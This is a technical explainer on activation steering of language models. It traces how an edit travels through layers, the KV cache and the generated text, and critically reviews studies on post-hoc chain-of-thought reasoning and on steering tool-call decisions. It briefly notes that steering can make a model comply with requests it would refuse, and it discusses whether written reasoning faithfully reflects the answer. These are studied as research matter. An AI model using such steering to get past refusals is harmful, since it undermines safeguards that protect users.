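# Steering a model's reasoning and steering its choice of output: where an edit enters and whether it carries forward

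## Where a steering edit enters a model and how it can reach the answer

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. The experimenter picks a direction in the model's internal state, adds a multiple of it to that state partway through the computation, and lets the model continue. A well-chosen direction can make a model run a web search when it would have looked up the weather, or comply with a request it would have refused.

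Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes steering results harder to interpret. A steered model that gives a different answer may have reasoned its way to it, or may have reasoned much as before and then picked a different final word. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces text, because an edit at one word can influence words hundreds of positions later by more than one path.

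### How a transformer writes text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge even without steering.

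Almost all of these models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers: 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model. Each token position holds one long vector, and every layer adds its result to that vector. Researchers call it the residual stream, a term they credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer does its adding in two steps, which Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write as follows for the vector h at position i:

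h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The MLP, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream at the newest position into scores for the next token.

Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. The newest position, with query q, gives each available position j a weight aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where kⱼ is the key at position j and d is the key's dimension. The output is the weighted average of the values vⱼ, Σaⱼvⱼ / Σaⱼ. Roughly, a past token's key determines how much it counts, and its value determines what it contributes.

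Earlier positions never receive anything from later ones, so their keys and values stay the same once computed, and the program stores them in the KV cache (here, "the cache"). A first pass over the prompt fills the cache, and each generated token then adds one entry per layer. When the model processes its five-hundredth token, its only inputs are that token's identity and the cache, so anything that happened earlier can affect this step only through them.

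A reasoning model's text has three parts. The prompt comes first, followed by the reasoning block, or chain of thought, where the model writes intermediate steps. The last part is the answer or, when the model acts as an agent, a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a program to run and gives its inputs. For example, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ask a model whether a sentence about sport is plausible and offer two options. The model writes some reasoning, then ends with a set phrase and the letter A or B. That letter is the only token that states the answer. Output selection is the step at which the model scores the candidates for such a token and one of them is chosen.

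The same layers process the words of a model's reasoning and the letter of its answer, so an experimenter who leaves steering on throughout steers both.

### What a steering edit consists of

In its simplest form, a steering edit replaces the residual stream h at some layer and position with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. The technique goes back to activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced by subtracting a model's internal state on one prompt ("Hate") from its state on another ("Love") and adding the difference while the model processed a third.

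The formula doesn't specify where the vector comes from, where the experimenter adds it, or for how long. Papers often conflate these choices, which makes their results easy to misread.

Cox and colleagues compute their vector at the last token before the reasoning starts, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They average the residual stream there over the questions that the model went on to answer yes, do the same for those it answered no, and take the difference. But they add the vector at every token after the colon, through the reasoning and the answer. Because they don't edit the model's state before it reasons, their experiment doesn't show that changing that state changes the answer.

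*Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, computes its steering vector and adds it at the same position, the last prompt token. For each tool, it averages the model's state at that token over two or three example requests. It takes the difference between two of these averages as the steering vector and adds it once, at the last prompt token of a new request. In the main tests, the prompt already contains the opening of the tool call, so the model writes the tool's name next, with no reasoning in between. *VERS* (2026) instead edits at paragraph boundaries inside the reasoning block. In the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, these edits start only at the 256th generated token, and the answer itself receives none.

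A vector can also be trained rather than taken from a position. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vector of zeros and trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems.

The edit site is the layer and the token positions at which the experimenter adds the vector. Conventions for naming the layer differ. Turner and colleagues add their vector to the input of the layer they name, whereas Sinii and colleagues add theirs to the output. An edit "at layer 20" therefore changes layer 20's keys and values under the first convention but not under the second.

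Edits also differ in duration. A single edit acts at one token position, and the model then generates without further intervention. A continuous edit repeats at every generated token, including those of the final answer. Some methods fall in between, such as the one in *VERS* and the short run of edits starting at the final prompt token that Zhu and Zhu study.

The site and duration of an edit also affect how strongly an experimenter can steer a model before its text becomes incoherent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four common choices. With a Gemma model, the largest steering factor in its experiments was 50 for edits at either the last prompt token or all output tokens, 5 for edits at all prompt tokens, and 3 for edits everywhere. The values for a Llama model were the same, except that 80 replaced 50. The factor had to be lower when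 the edit covered the whole prompt, but not when it was only repeated through the output.

Values of α also can't be compared directly between papers. *VERS* scales its vector to the length of the state it modifies, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the state. Wu and colleagues mostly multiply a raw difference between averages by 0.7, while Cox and colleagues multiply a different raw difference by up to 20. We can't tell from these values which edit was stronger without knowing the lengths of the vectors.

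### Three routes from the edit to the answer

The direct route is the shortest. The experimenter adds αv at some position, the layers above process the altered state, and the scores for the next token change. This route reaches only the token immediately after the edited position.

Those upper layers alter the vector as it passes through them. Sinii and colleagues steered at one layer and tracked the resulting change in the layers above using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, the change at the next layer pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a similarity to the average change of at least 0.8. Further up, the similarity fell but stayed above 0.3. The change in these later layers was also almost at right angles to the steering vectors trained for them. This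 is some evidence that an early edit is not equivalent to a late one.

The cache route begins at the same position. The layers above the edit compute that token's keys and values from the altered state, and the program caches them. Every later token then attends to these altered entries, even after the experimenter stops steering.

An altered key changes how much weight later tokens give to the edited position, and an altered value changes what they get from it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared the two in a case study on refusal. When all the attention weights were frozen, so that steering could no longer change how much attention any token received, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families. Most of the effect that passed through attention therefore came through the values, though the balance may differ for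 behaviours other than refusal.

Zhu and Zhu give a mathematical reason to expect large effects from this route: under certain conditions, adding a vector to the last prompt token affects an attention head exactly as an extra prompt token would. Suppose a later position gives weight aₙ to the last prompt token, whose value is vₙ, and would give weight aₚ to an extra token with value vₚ. To imitate the extra token, the edited token has to receive the combined weight aₙ + aₚ and supply the weighted average of the two values, (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ)/(aₙ + aₚ). A single added vector can do both if some direction in the residual stream changes the key without changing the value, and if the later position's query is sensitive to that change. The proof covers one layer and holds the other internal states fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not extend it to a whole model. The same vector is also no longer an exact match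 for later positions whose queries differ in certain directions, though the error grows at most in proportion to the distance between the queries.

In the text route, a steering edit affects later output through the tokens the model generates. If the edit changes the scores enough for the model to choose a different token, that token joins the context the model continues from, and it stays there after the steering is switched off.

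Sinii and colleagues trained a steering vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the untrained model and a fully trained one. The vector mainly raised the probability of the word "To" at the start of the solution. When they appended "To" to each of the untrained model's prompts, without steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a good opening word and the solution the model wrote after it.

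In an ordinary steered run, the cache and text routes operate together because an edit that alters the stored states usually alters some of the words too. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a way to separate the two routes. They had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names. They steered the model toward a pleasant or an unpleasant state while it wrote about one of the places, then switched steering off and asked it to choose between them.

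To measure the text route, Berg and Kaiser ran the finished conversation through the model again without steering, which kept the words the same but rebuilt the cache unsteered. The words alone still shifted the choice, and the original steered cache shifted it further, although every visible token was identical. In a second version, the model wrote all the passages unsteered, and they steered it only while it processed those passages to build the cache. The cache still affected the choice, and this effect was robust in five of the seven models, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

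The cache can also make a difference within a single number. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes two runs, one with a single edit before the answer and one without. Both produced the digit 1. The edit was over by then, but one run completed the number as 17 and the other as 15. Both runs continued from the same text, so the difference could come only from the states stored in the cache.

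### One edit, traced through the layers

Take a model with 32 layers, and suppose the experimenter adds αv once, after layer 20, at the third token of the reasoning block.

Layers 1 to 20 have already run at that position, so their cached keys and values are unchanged. The edit also can't affect the prompt or the first two reasoning tokens, because later positions don't influence earlier ones. Layer 21 receives h + αv instead of h, so it and every layer above it, up to layer 32, compute altered keys and values for this token. The direct route ends at the output scores, which are also altered and decide the fourth reasoning token.

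Suppose first that the altered scores did not change which token the model chose. When the model processes the fourth token, layers 1 to 20 do exactly what they would have done without the edit. In layer 21, the fourth token attends to the third token's altered key and value, which changes the output of attention. From layer 22 upwards, the fourth token's keys and values are therefore altered too. The fifth token attends to the altered keys and values of both, and so on. By the time the model reaches its answer, every position since the edit may be affected by it.

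If a different fourth token did win, the change starts at the bottom of the stack, because layer 1 receives a different word.

| Position | Layers with altered keys and values if the text stays the same | If the edit changes the fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the edit | none | none |
| Third reasoning token (edited) | 21–32 | 21–32 |
| Fourth reasoning token | 22–32 | 1–32 |
| Fifth reasoning token | 22–32 | 2–32, or 1–32 if this token changes too |

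The edit may still not affect the answer. Later tokens may give the third token little weight, or the traces of the edit may be too weak to change which of two answers the model chooses. The architecture determines which paths the edit can take to the answer, but only an experiment can show how much of its effect they carry.

### Why the last layer is different

Moving the same edit from layer 20 to the output of layer 32 removes most of these effects. No layer remains to compute keys and values from the altered state, so the cache is unchanged. The edit directly changes only the scores for the next token, so it can affect later tokens only if it changes which token is chosen.

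Wu and colleagues ran into this limit. Four of the 15 tools in their main test had names beginning with "get", including `get_weather` and `get_news`. Steering a weather request toward the news tool at the last layer raises the score of "get", which the model would have written anyway. The model then continues from an unedited cache and writes `get_weather`. Under greedy decoding, two last-layer edits that produce the same first token must produce the same continuation.

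This limits how many switches can succeed, and Wu and colleagues could calculate the limit in advance. There are 210 ways to steer from one of 15 tools to another. The 12 that lead from one "get" tool to another all fail. A request for any of the other 11 tools can reach at most one of the four "get" tools, because the continuation after "get" is always the same, which rules out another 33. Of the remaining 165, the three most steerable models switched 161 to 163. When Wu and colleagues renamed the tools so that each began with a different token, the "get" tools became as easy to reach as the rest.

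### Why continuous edits are hard to interpret

A continuous edit uses all three routes at every step. At each generated token, it shifts the scores for the next token, alters the cached keys and values, and may change the word chosen. The next token is then edited too, in addition to inheriting earlier changes through the cache and the text. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the effect as spreading vertically through the layers and horizontally through the tokens. They warn that small changes can compound and degrade the text, which is part of their case for modifying the cache once instead. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, also worry about quality and confine their edits to a few prompt tokens. These edits then act mainly through the cache.

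A continuous edit is still active when the model states its answer, which makes it hard to tell what steering changed. Suppose a model's reasoning ends by supporting option A. Just before the answer letter, the edit enters the residual stream again and may raise B's score above A's. The answer would then flip even though the reasoning still supported A. In another run, the same edit could introduce a false premise in the second sentence of the reasoning. B would follow from that premise, and the edit at the end would be unnecessary. Both runs count equally toward the flip rate, the share of cases in which steering changes the answer.

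Stopping the edit before the answer removes its direct effect on the answer, but the model still uses the altered cache and the altered words to select what it outputs. So even then, a changed answer doesn't show whether steering changed the reasoning, the selection of the answer, or both.

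## Steering a yes-or-no answer at every generated token

A model may in effect settle on an answer before it starts to write its reasoning, so that the reasoning only leads up to a conclusion it has already reached. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for it by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it, and found that models relied on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, the revised version of their paper on post-hoc reasoning, looked for the settled answer in the model's internal state and then steered the model toward the opposite one. They apply the edit at every generated token, so it is still active when the model writes its answer.

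### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but don't get the reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning models to deliberate at length. They were Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks. In Anachronisms, the model judges whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and in Social Chemistry, whether an action is acceptable. In Logical Deduction, it judges a statement against a few premises, for example about the order of three books on a shelf. Every prompt included four worked examples with short reasoning, and the "yes" and "no" options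 appeared as A and B in random order.

The steering vector is the difference between the model's average states at the colon before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. Cox and colleagues first used it as a probe, a simple test of whether a model's internal state contains some piece of information. For 500 new questions per task, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector and the model's state at the colon. If the "yes" questions score higher than the "no" questions, the final answer can be read from the model's state before it writes any reasoning.

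They summarise the results as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models and their average accuracy with and without reasoning.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
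| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

Cox and colleagues attribute the low scores on Logical Deduction to the fact that reasoning helps on that task. If a model works out the order of the books as it writes, the answer does not yet exist at the colon, so no probe can find it there. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* is consistent with this explanation. It identifies a direction at the end of each answer option that tracks whether the model treats the option as correct. Steering with this direction made models write reasoning in support of the chosen option, but post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that called for step-by-step mathematics.

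That explanation can't fully account for the results, though. Reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding (9.4 points on average) as on Logical Deduction (9.7 points), yet the sports probes were much better. Within Logical Deduction, the pattern across models is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the best probe, at 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst, at 0.688. Gemma 2 2B was right only 62% of the time, and Cox and colleagues sampled answers rather than decoding greedily. Some of its answers may have depended on chance, which would make them hard to predict from the prompt.

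### What the edit does and how often answers flip

The model may not use an answer that a probe can read from its state, so Cox and colleagues also tested steering. At the layer where the probe worked best, they added αw at every token after the colon, where w is the steering vector. The state at the colon is unchanged, so the model picks the first word of its reasoning without steering. The edit starts when the model processes that word and continues through the rest of the reasoning, the phrase "The best answer is:" and the token just before the letter. The model computes the scores for A and B from the state at that last token, so the edit acts directly on the choice of letter.

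They steered only on questions the model had originally answered correctly, pushing "yes" answers toward "no" and "no" answers toward "yes". They raised α to 20 in steps of 2. They report that steering flipped more than 50% of answers, though the rate depended on the model, the task and the steering strength.

Any large enough disturbance might make a model change its answer, so Cox and colleagues compared w with random vectors of the same length. They drew a new random vector for each question, orthogonal to w so that it contained no component of w. In every combination of model and task, w flipped more answers than the random vectors did.

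The random vectors still had a sizeable effect, and their flip rate generally levelled off at around 50%. This is the expected rate if strong steering leaves the model unable to do the task but still able to answer in the right format, because it would then pick between the two options more or less at random and differ from its original answer half the time. A 50% flip rate at high strength is therefore weak evidence of control over the answer. A rate well above 50%, or a large effect at a strength where random vectors do little, is better evidence. The gap between w and the random vectors was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random vectors disturbed those models less. The effect of w was about equal in all five models.

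The flip rates also exclude many failed responses. As α grew, the models more often wrote text with no extractable answer, and Cox and colleagues omitted any setting with fewer than 20 usable answers. Most of their tests ended before α reached 20 for this reason.

The comparison with random vectors makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that w represents an answer formed before the reasoning. A vector that pushed the model toward "yes" regardless of any answer it had already formed would also beat a random one.

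Cox and colleagues converted w into vocabulary scores, as if it were the model's final state, to see what it might represent. Many of the top-scoring tokens were meaningless fragments, but others were words like "impossible", "unlikely" and "unacceptable". They conclude that w stands for a general concept, such as implausibility, and not for "my answer is A". The random order of the options supports this, because a vector that always favoured A would be no use for steering toward "no". The layers above the edit must therefore match the concept to the right letter, but this could happen at the very end, when the model is about to write the letter and the edit has just added the concept again.

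### False premises and unsupported answers

Cox and colleagues also examined the reasoning in responses that steering had flipped to the wrong answer. Take the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw", which is implausible because Messi plays football and free throws belong to basketball. A model steered toward "plausible" can reach that answer in two ways that matter here:

- In confabulation, it states a false premise that supports the steered answer. It might write that Messi is a basketball player and that free throws are part of basketball, and conclude that the sentence is plausible.
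- In non-entailment, its premises are true but don't support the answer. It might write that Messi is a footballer and that free throws are part of basketball, and still conclude that the sentence is plausible.

When a response contains a false premise and its answer doesn't follow either, they call it hallucination.

In one case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B's reasoning included the fact that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, but its answer was that this was implausible. In one confabulation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B's reasoning equated "telling on people" with whistleblowing, and its answer was that telling on people was appropriate.

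In an earlier post by Cox and colleagues, GPT-4 classified 34 of 69 flipped Gemma 2 9B responses to sports questions as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation. The larger study used GPT-5-mini as the judge and covered more models and strengths, and its results were more mixed. To check the judge's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it classify 200 randomly chosen responses a second time. On the first pass, it had labelled 108 of them hallucination (neither true premises nor a conclusion that followed), 47 confabulation, 40 non-entailment and five sound reasoning. Those last five labels must be mistakes, because every answer was wrong. Hallucination became more common as steering got stronger, which suggests that many of the flips came with general damage to the model's reasoning.

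The two passes agreed on 81.5% of the labels. Of the 40 responses first labelled non-entailment, the judge kept 29 and moved the other 11 to hallucination. In those 11 cases, its verdict on whether the premises were true changed between passes. Overall, the judge repeated its verdict on whether any premise was false in 92% of cases, and on whether the answer followed in 89.5%.

The earlier post takes confabulation as a sign of planning, in which the model chooses false premises to suit a conclusion it already has. It also considers another explanation, that steering corrupts the model's factual beliefs and the model then reasons from them to its answer. Cox and colleagues find this unlikely when steering is toward "plausible". A model can make a sentence implausible by denying almost any fact about it, but to make one plausible, it needs a false premise that places the athlete and the action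 in the same sport. The responses did this with many different sports.

However, a simpler explanation than planning fits the examples in the post. When asked whether De'Aaron Fox scored a bicycle kick, the steered model first wrote, correctly, that he is a basketball player, then described the bicycle kick as common in basketball. In the post's other two confabulations, the model also made a true statement about the athlete and then a false one that assigned the action to his sport. The edit was active when the model named the sport for the second time, and a push toward "these things go together" at that moment would be enough to make it repeat the sport it had just written.

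### Whether the effect bypasses the written reasoning

Cox and colleagues conclude from non-entailment that steering can affect the answer through some pathway that bypasses the written reasoning, rather than only by changing what the model writes. In these cases, the model changes its answer even though the premises in its reasoning stay true and still support the original one. Their earlier post says the effect "skips" the reasoning. In confabulation, the effect passes through the reasoning instead.

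This argument shows that the written premises can't account for every flip, but it doesn't show which pathway accounts for the others. The edits made during the reasoning may alter the cached keys and values, and the model may read its answer from those instead of from the words. Or the edit at the token before the letter may push the model directly toward the steered answer. If so, the reasoning went much as it would have without steering, and the edit then overrode its conclusion. Direct biasing of the answer tokens fits the cases where the reasoning doesn't entail the answer just as well as a hidden commitment does.

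Confabulation is ambiguous for the same reason: the edit at the end might have flipped the answer even if the premises had been true.

The obvious next experiment is to steer during the reasoning and stop before the answer phrase. When preparing texts for a different test, Cox and colleagues found that models sometimes give their verdict before the answer phrase, with a remark such as "This is implausible because". The edit would have to end before any such remark.

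If they fell to the level of the random vectors, that would mean they had depended on steering while the model stated its answer. The vector would then control the model's choice of output, and we would learn little about how models reason from the non-entailment cases. Models might still settle on an answer early in a way that this kind of steering doesn't reveal.

If the flip rate hardly changed, the final edits were unnecessary, and the text, the cache or both carried the effect. The non-entailment cases would be the most informative. If a response gave true premises and then, after steering had stopped, an unsupported answer, a push on the answer letter could not be the cause. The text would still support the original answer, so the altered cache would be the most likely cause. That would be much stronger evidence for the view that Cox and colleagues favour.

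If only some of the flips disappear, those with confabulated answers might survive while those with non-entailed answers are lost. That would suggest that false premises are enough to flip an answer when the model writes them, and that direct biasing explains the other flips. To check whether the cache also contributed to the surviving flips, an experimenter could run the same steered text through the unsteered model, as Berg and Kaiser did in their experiment on choices between two places.

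*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) restricts its edit in a similar way. It adds a vector at one layer to the tokens of a single reasoning step, keeps the step's text fixed, and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the step contains a deliberate error, for instance, steering can make the model disregard it and return to the correct answer. An edit that covers only part of the reasoning can therefore affect the answer. But this vector controls how much the model uses a step, so we can't infer from this result whether the yes-or-no vector would work the same way.

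Stopping early would not test the state at the colon, even if it gave a clear result. Testing that state would require an edit at the colon itself.

### Replacing the reasoning text

Cox and colleagues also tested, without steering, how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning and let the model answer again. In one version, they used an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 slightly edited the original reasoning so that it supported the wrong answer without stating it.

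| Task | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% |

With an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The two exceptions were both on sports questions, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32% of its answers and Gemma 2 9B changed 52%. Gemma's figure probably overstates how much its answers depend on reasoning. In the separate accuracy test, it got 77.8% of sports questions right without reasoning and 89.0% with it, so removing the reasoning could have made at most about a quarter of its correct answers wrong. The 52% figure is about twice that, which suggests that the ellipsis itself disrupted the model.

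The results for incorrect reasoning are harder to reconcile with the model having firmly committed to an answer. On Anachronisms, the probes could read the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and reasoning barely improved accuracy. Yet incorrect reasoning changed the most answers there, up to 78% in the two larger Qwen models. A model can evidently have a readable answer at the colon and still follow reasoning that contradicts it. Cox and colleagues say the model holds such an answer "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override it.

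If a few changed words can overturn an answer without any steering, the false premises that a steered model writes can plausibly do the same. The text route may therefore be strong even in tasks where the answer is readable from the start.

### Weaker effects in reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the probe and steering experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes performed much worse than in the instruction-tuned models except on Anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Steering along the probe direction had a negligible effect compared with random vectors on every task, even Anachronisms.

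They suggest that reasoning models work out most of their answers while they write, because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. That would explain why the probes did poorly on three of the tasks. On Anachronisms, though, the probe could read the answer before the model started writing, and steering still failed. A reasoning model's final answer may depend less on this early signal, as Cox and colleagues speculate, or this edit may be a poor way to change it.

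Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found a similar gap between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned to reason from text written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Their questions tested for cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. Each question had a "lure", the wrong answer that the bias would suggest. They computed a direction before the model began to write and added it throughout generation.

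In the instruction-tuned Llama model, steering from α = +5 to α = −5 smoothly raised the share of lured answers from 31% to 69%, a range of 37.5 points before rounding, and no response became incoherent. These figures cover the three categories of bias to which the models were most vulnerable. In the reasoning-distilled model, Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers and found only small, irregular changes, with a range of 5 points at layer 31. A probe could still distinguish biased from unbiased cases in this model's internal state, even though steering along the same kind of direction did not control the answer.

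The edits may have failed partly because they were the wrong strength. Liu and Sreedhar used the same fixed scale in both models, and a vector of the same length can have very different effects in each. Their tests aimed at the final answer also showed no effect, but in those tests the edits had barely changed the model's output probabilities on the prompt. They accept that a better-calibrated edit, or one spread across several layers, might work.

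Reasoning models do respond to steering in the right place, so the weak results above can't be explained by immunity to steering. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks at the moments when a model proposes an answer partway through its reasoning and may then backtrack. Adding a confidence direction at only the last token of the proposal changed how likely the model was to backtrack, and did so more reliably than rewriting the text to sound more or less confident. This finding doesn't contradict the weak results, because the edit targets the decision to keep reasoning rather than the answer.

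### Where a vector comes from and where it acts

The vector that Cox and colleagues computed at the colon was effective in the instruction-tuned models, but *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to infer that the state at the colon controls the answer. Ye, Ran and colleagues kept the steering method fixed and varied only the text and token positions used to compute the vector. They always added the vector during generation, never while the model processed the prompt.

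The targets included making a model mention coffee, write in an emoji-heavy style, refuse a request or give nonsensical answers. Some vectors came from a prompt that asked for the behaviour, with no response yet, and others came from a response that already showed it, such as text full of emoji, without the prompt. Vectors from the last token of the prompt alone had an average success rate of 0.476 across three models, compared with 0.198 to 0.216 for vectors from the response alone. These are the best scores over many layers and strengths, so they don't show how well each source would work with settings chosen in advance.

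Ye and colleagues argue that steering vectors are best taken from the state just before the model produces the behaviour, which they call the execution boundary. They tested this on tasks such as naming the opposite of a word. Given "big", the model has to work out "small", and it has finished that computation once it has written the word. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors taken from text that already contained the answer.

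They also asked why vectors from completed responses sometimes work. Let v be such a vector and u a direction computed from execution-boundary states. They removed the part of v that lies along u:

v′ = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u

For vectors averaged over both the prompt and the response, this cut the success rate from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. Much of these vectors' usefulness therefore came from a component they shared with states from just before the behaviour.

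The model is also about to act at the colon before the reasoning, so a vector computed there unsurprisingly works well. But Ye and colleagues and Cox and colleagues both added their best vectors to later tokens, where they could affect each new word as the model produced it, and left the prompt states they came from unedited. A vector computed at one position can capture what the model is about to do and change what it does when added at another, even if the original state has little influence on the outcome.

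## Steering whether a tool is called, with and without reasoning

A model with access to tools has to decide whether to call one or reply in text for each request. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ask whether reasoning models make this decision while they reason or before they start. Like Cox and colleagues, they read the decision from the model's state before the reasoning block and then steer along a direction computed at that point. But the two models they steer, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, are reasoning models, and Qwen3-4B can also run with its reasoning switched off, which let them compare steering with and without a reasoning block in the same model.

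### The two benchmarks

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built *When2Call*, the main benchmark for testing whether models avoid calling a tool when they shouldn't. They took questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use, and had a language model write variants of them. Each original question has a correct tool call. One variant leaves out information the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. Another asks for something related that the tool can't do, such as a student's grades when the tool only covers student records, so the model should say that it can't help. The test set has 1,295 questions where a call is correct, 1,062 that need a follow-up question and 1,295 that the model can't answer.

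Esakkiraja and colleagues report different proportions for the same benchmark, including about 57% tool calls and 12% direct answers, although Ross and colleagues designed it so that a direct answer is never correct. The discrepancy doesn't affect the flip rates, which compare each steered action with the model's unsteered action, not with the correct one.

The second benchmark combines two parts of BFCL. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes BFCL Simple as supplying one tool and requiring one call. In BFCL Irrelevance, none of the tools fits the request, and the mismatch is often easy to spot. Both benchmarks draw on BFCL's "live" questions, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

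### Reading the decision before and during reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues recorded the model's state at nine positions, from the last prompt token to the first token after the reasoning. At each position, and at about every fourth layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

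The scores then fell sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by its end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, as the model checks its first inclination. The dip might instead come from differences in what the model is writing at that point. The last prompt token is the same in every example, but 5% of the way into the reasoning, one response may be in the middle of a city's name while another is restating the request. The state has to represent that text too, which could make the decision harder for a simple probe to detect even if the decision hasn't changed.

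The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the decision changed during the reasoning or the early probe was wrong.

It's also unclear whether the early probe reads a decision. Models mostly call a tool when one fits the request, so a state that represented only "one of these tools fits" would predict the action well. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using only requests that no available tool could serve, and training a probe to predict when the model would call a tool anyway. With reasoning off, a probe at the last prompt token reached an AUC of 0.994 in Qwen3-4B, though they had excluded requests on which the model's behaviour varied between runs.

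With reasoning on, the early signal for these mistaken calls was weak. Ke and colleagues measured it by average precision, which is high when a probe ranks actual failures above other cases. It was only 0.083 at the last prompt token and rose to 0.676 just before the reasoning ended. The opposite mistake, failing to make a necessary call, was much easier to predict early, with average precision between 0.81 and 0.93 at the last prompt token across the Qwen3 models. How early a probe can read a decision therefore depends on the decision, and some mistaken calls seem to take shape during the reasoning.

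### How often steering changed the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues compute their steering vector from the model's states at the last prompt token. They average the states that preceded a tool call and subtract the average of those that preceded a reply without one. In the experiments, they add the vector both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates text, so the edit is active during the reasoning and when the model starts its tool call or reply. Their formula can make this look like a single edit because it shows the vector added at one layer and token position.

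They used 100 held-out examples for each direction of steering. Suppression subtracts the vector where the model had called a tool, and injection adds the vector where the model hadn't. The table gives flip rates at the highest strength, which was 12 except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where it was 30 because the model's states there were much larger.

| Model and benchmark | Suppression, thinking | Suppression, no thinking | Injection, thinking | Injection, no thinking |
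|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |
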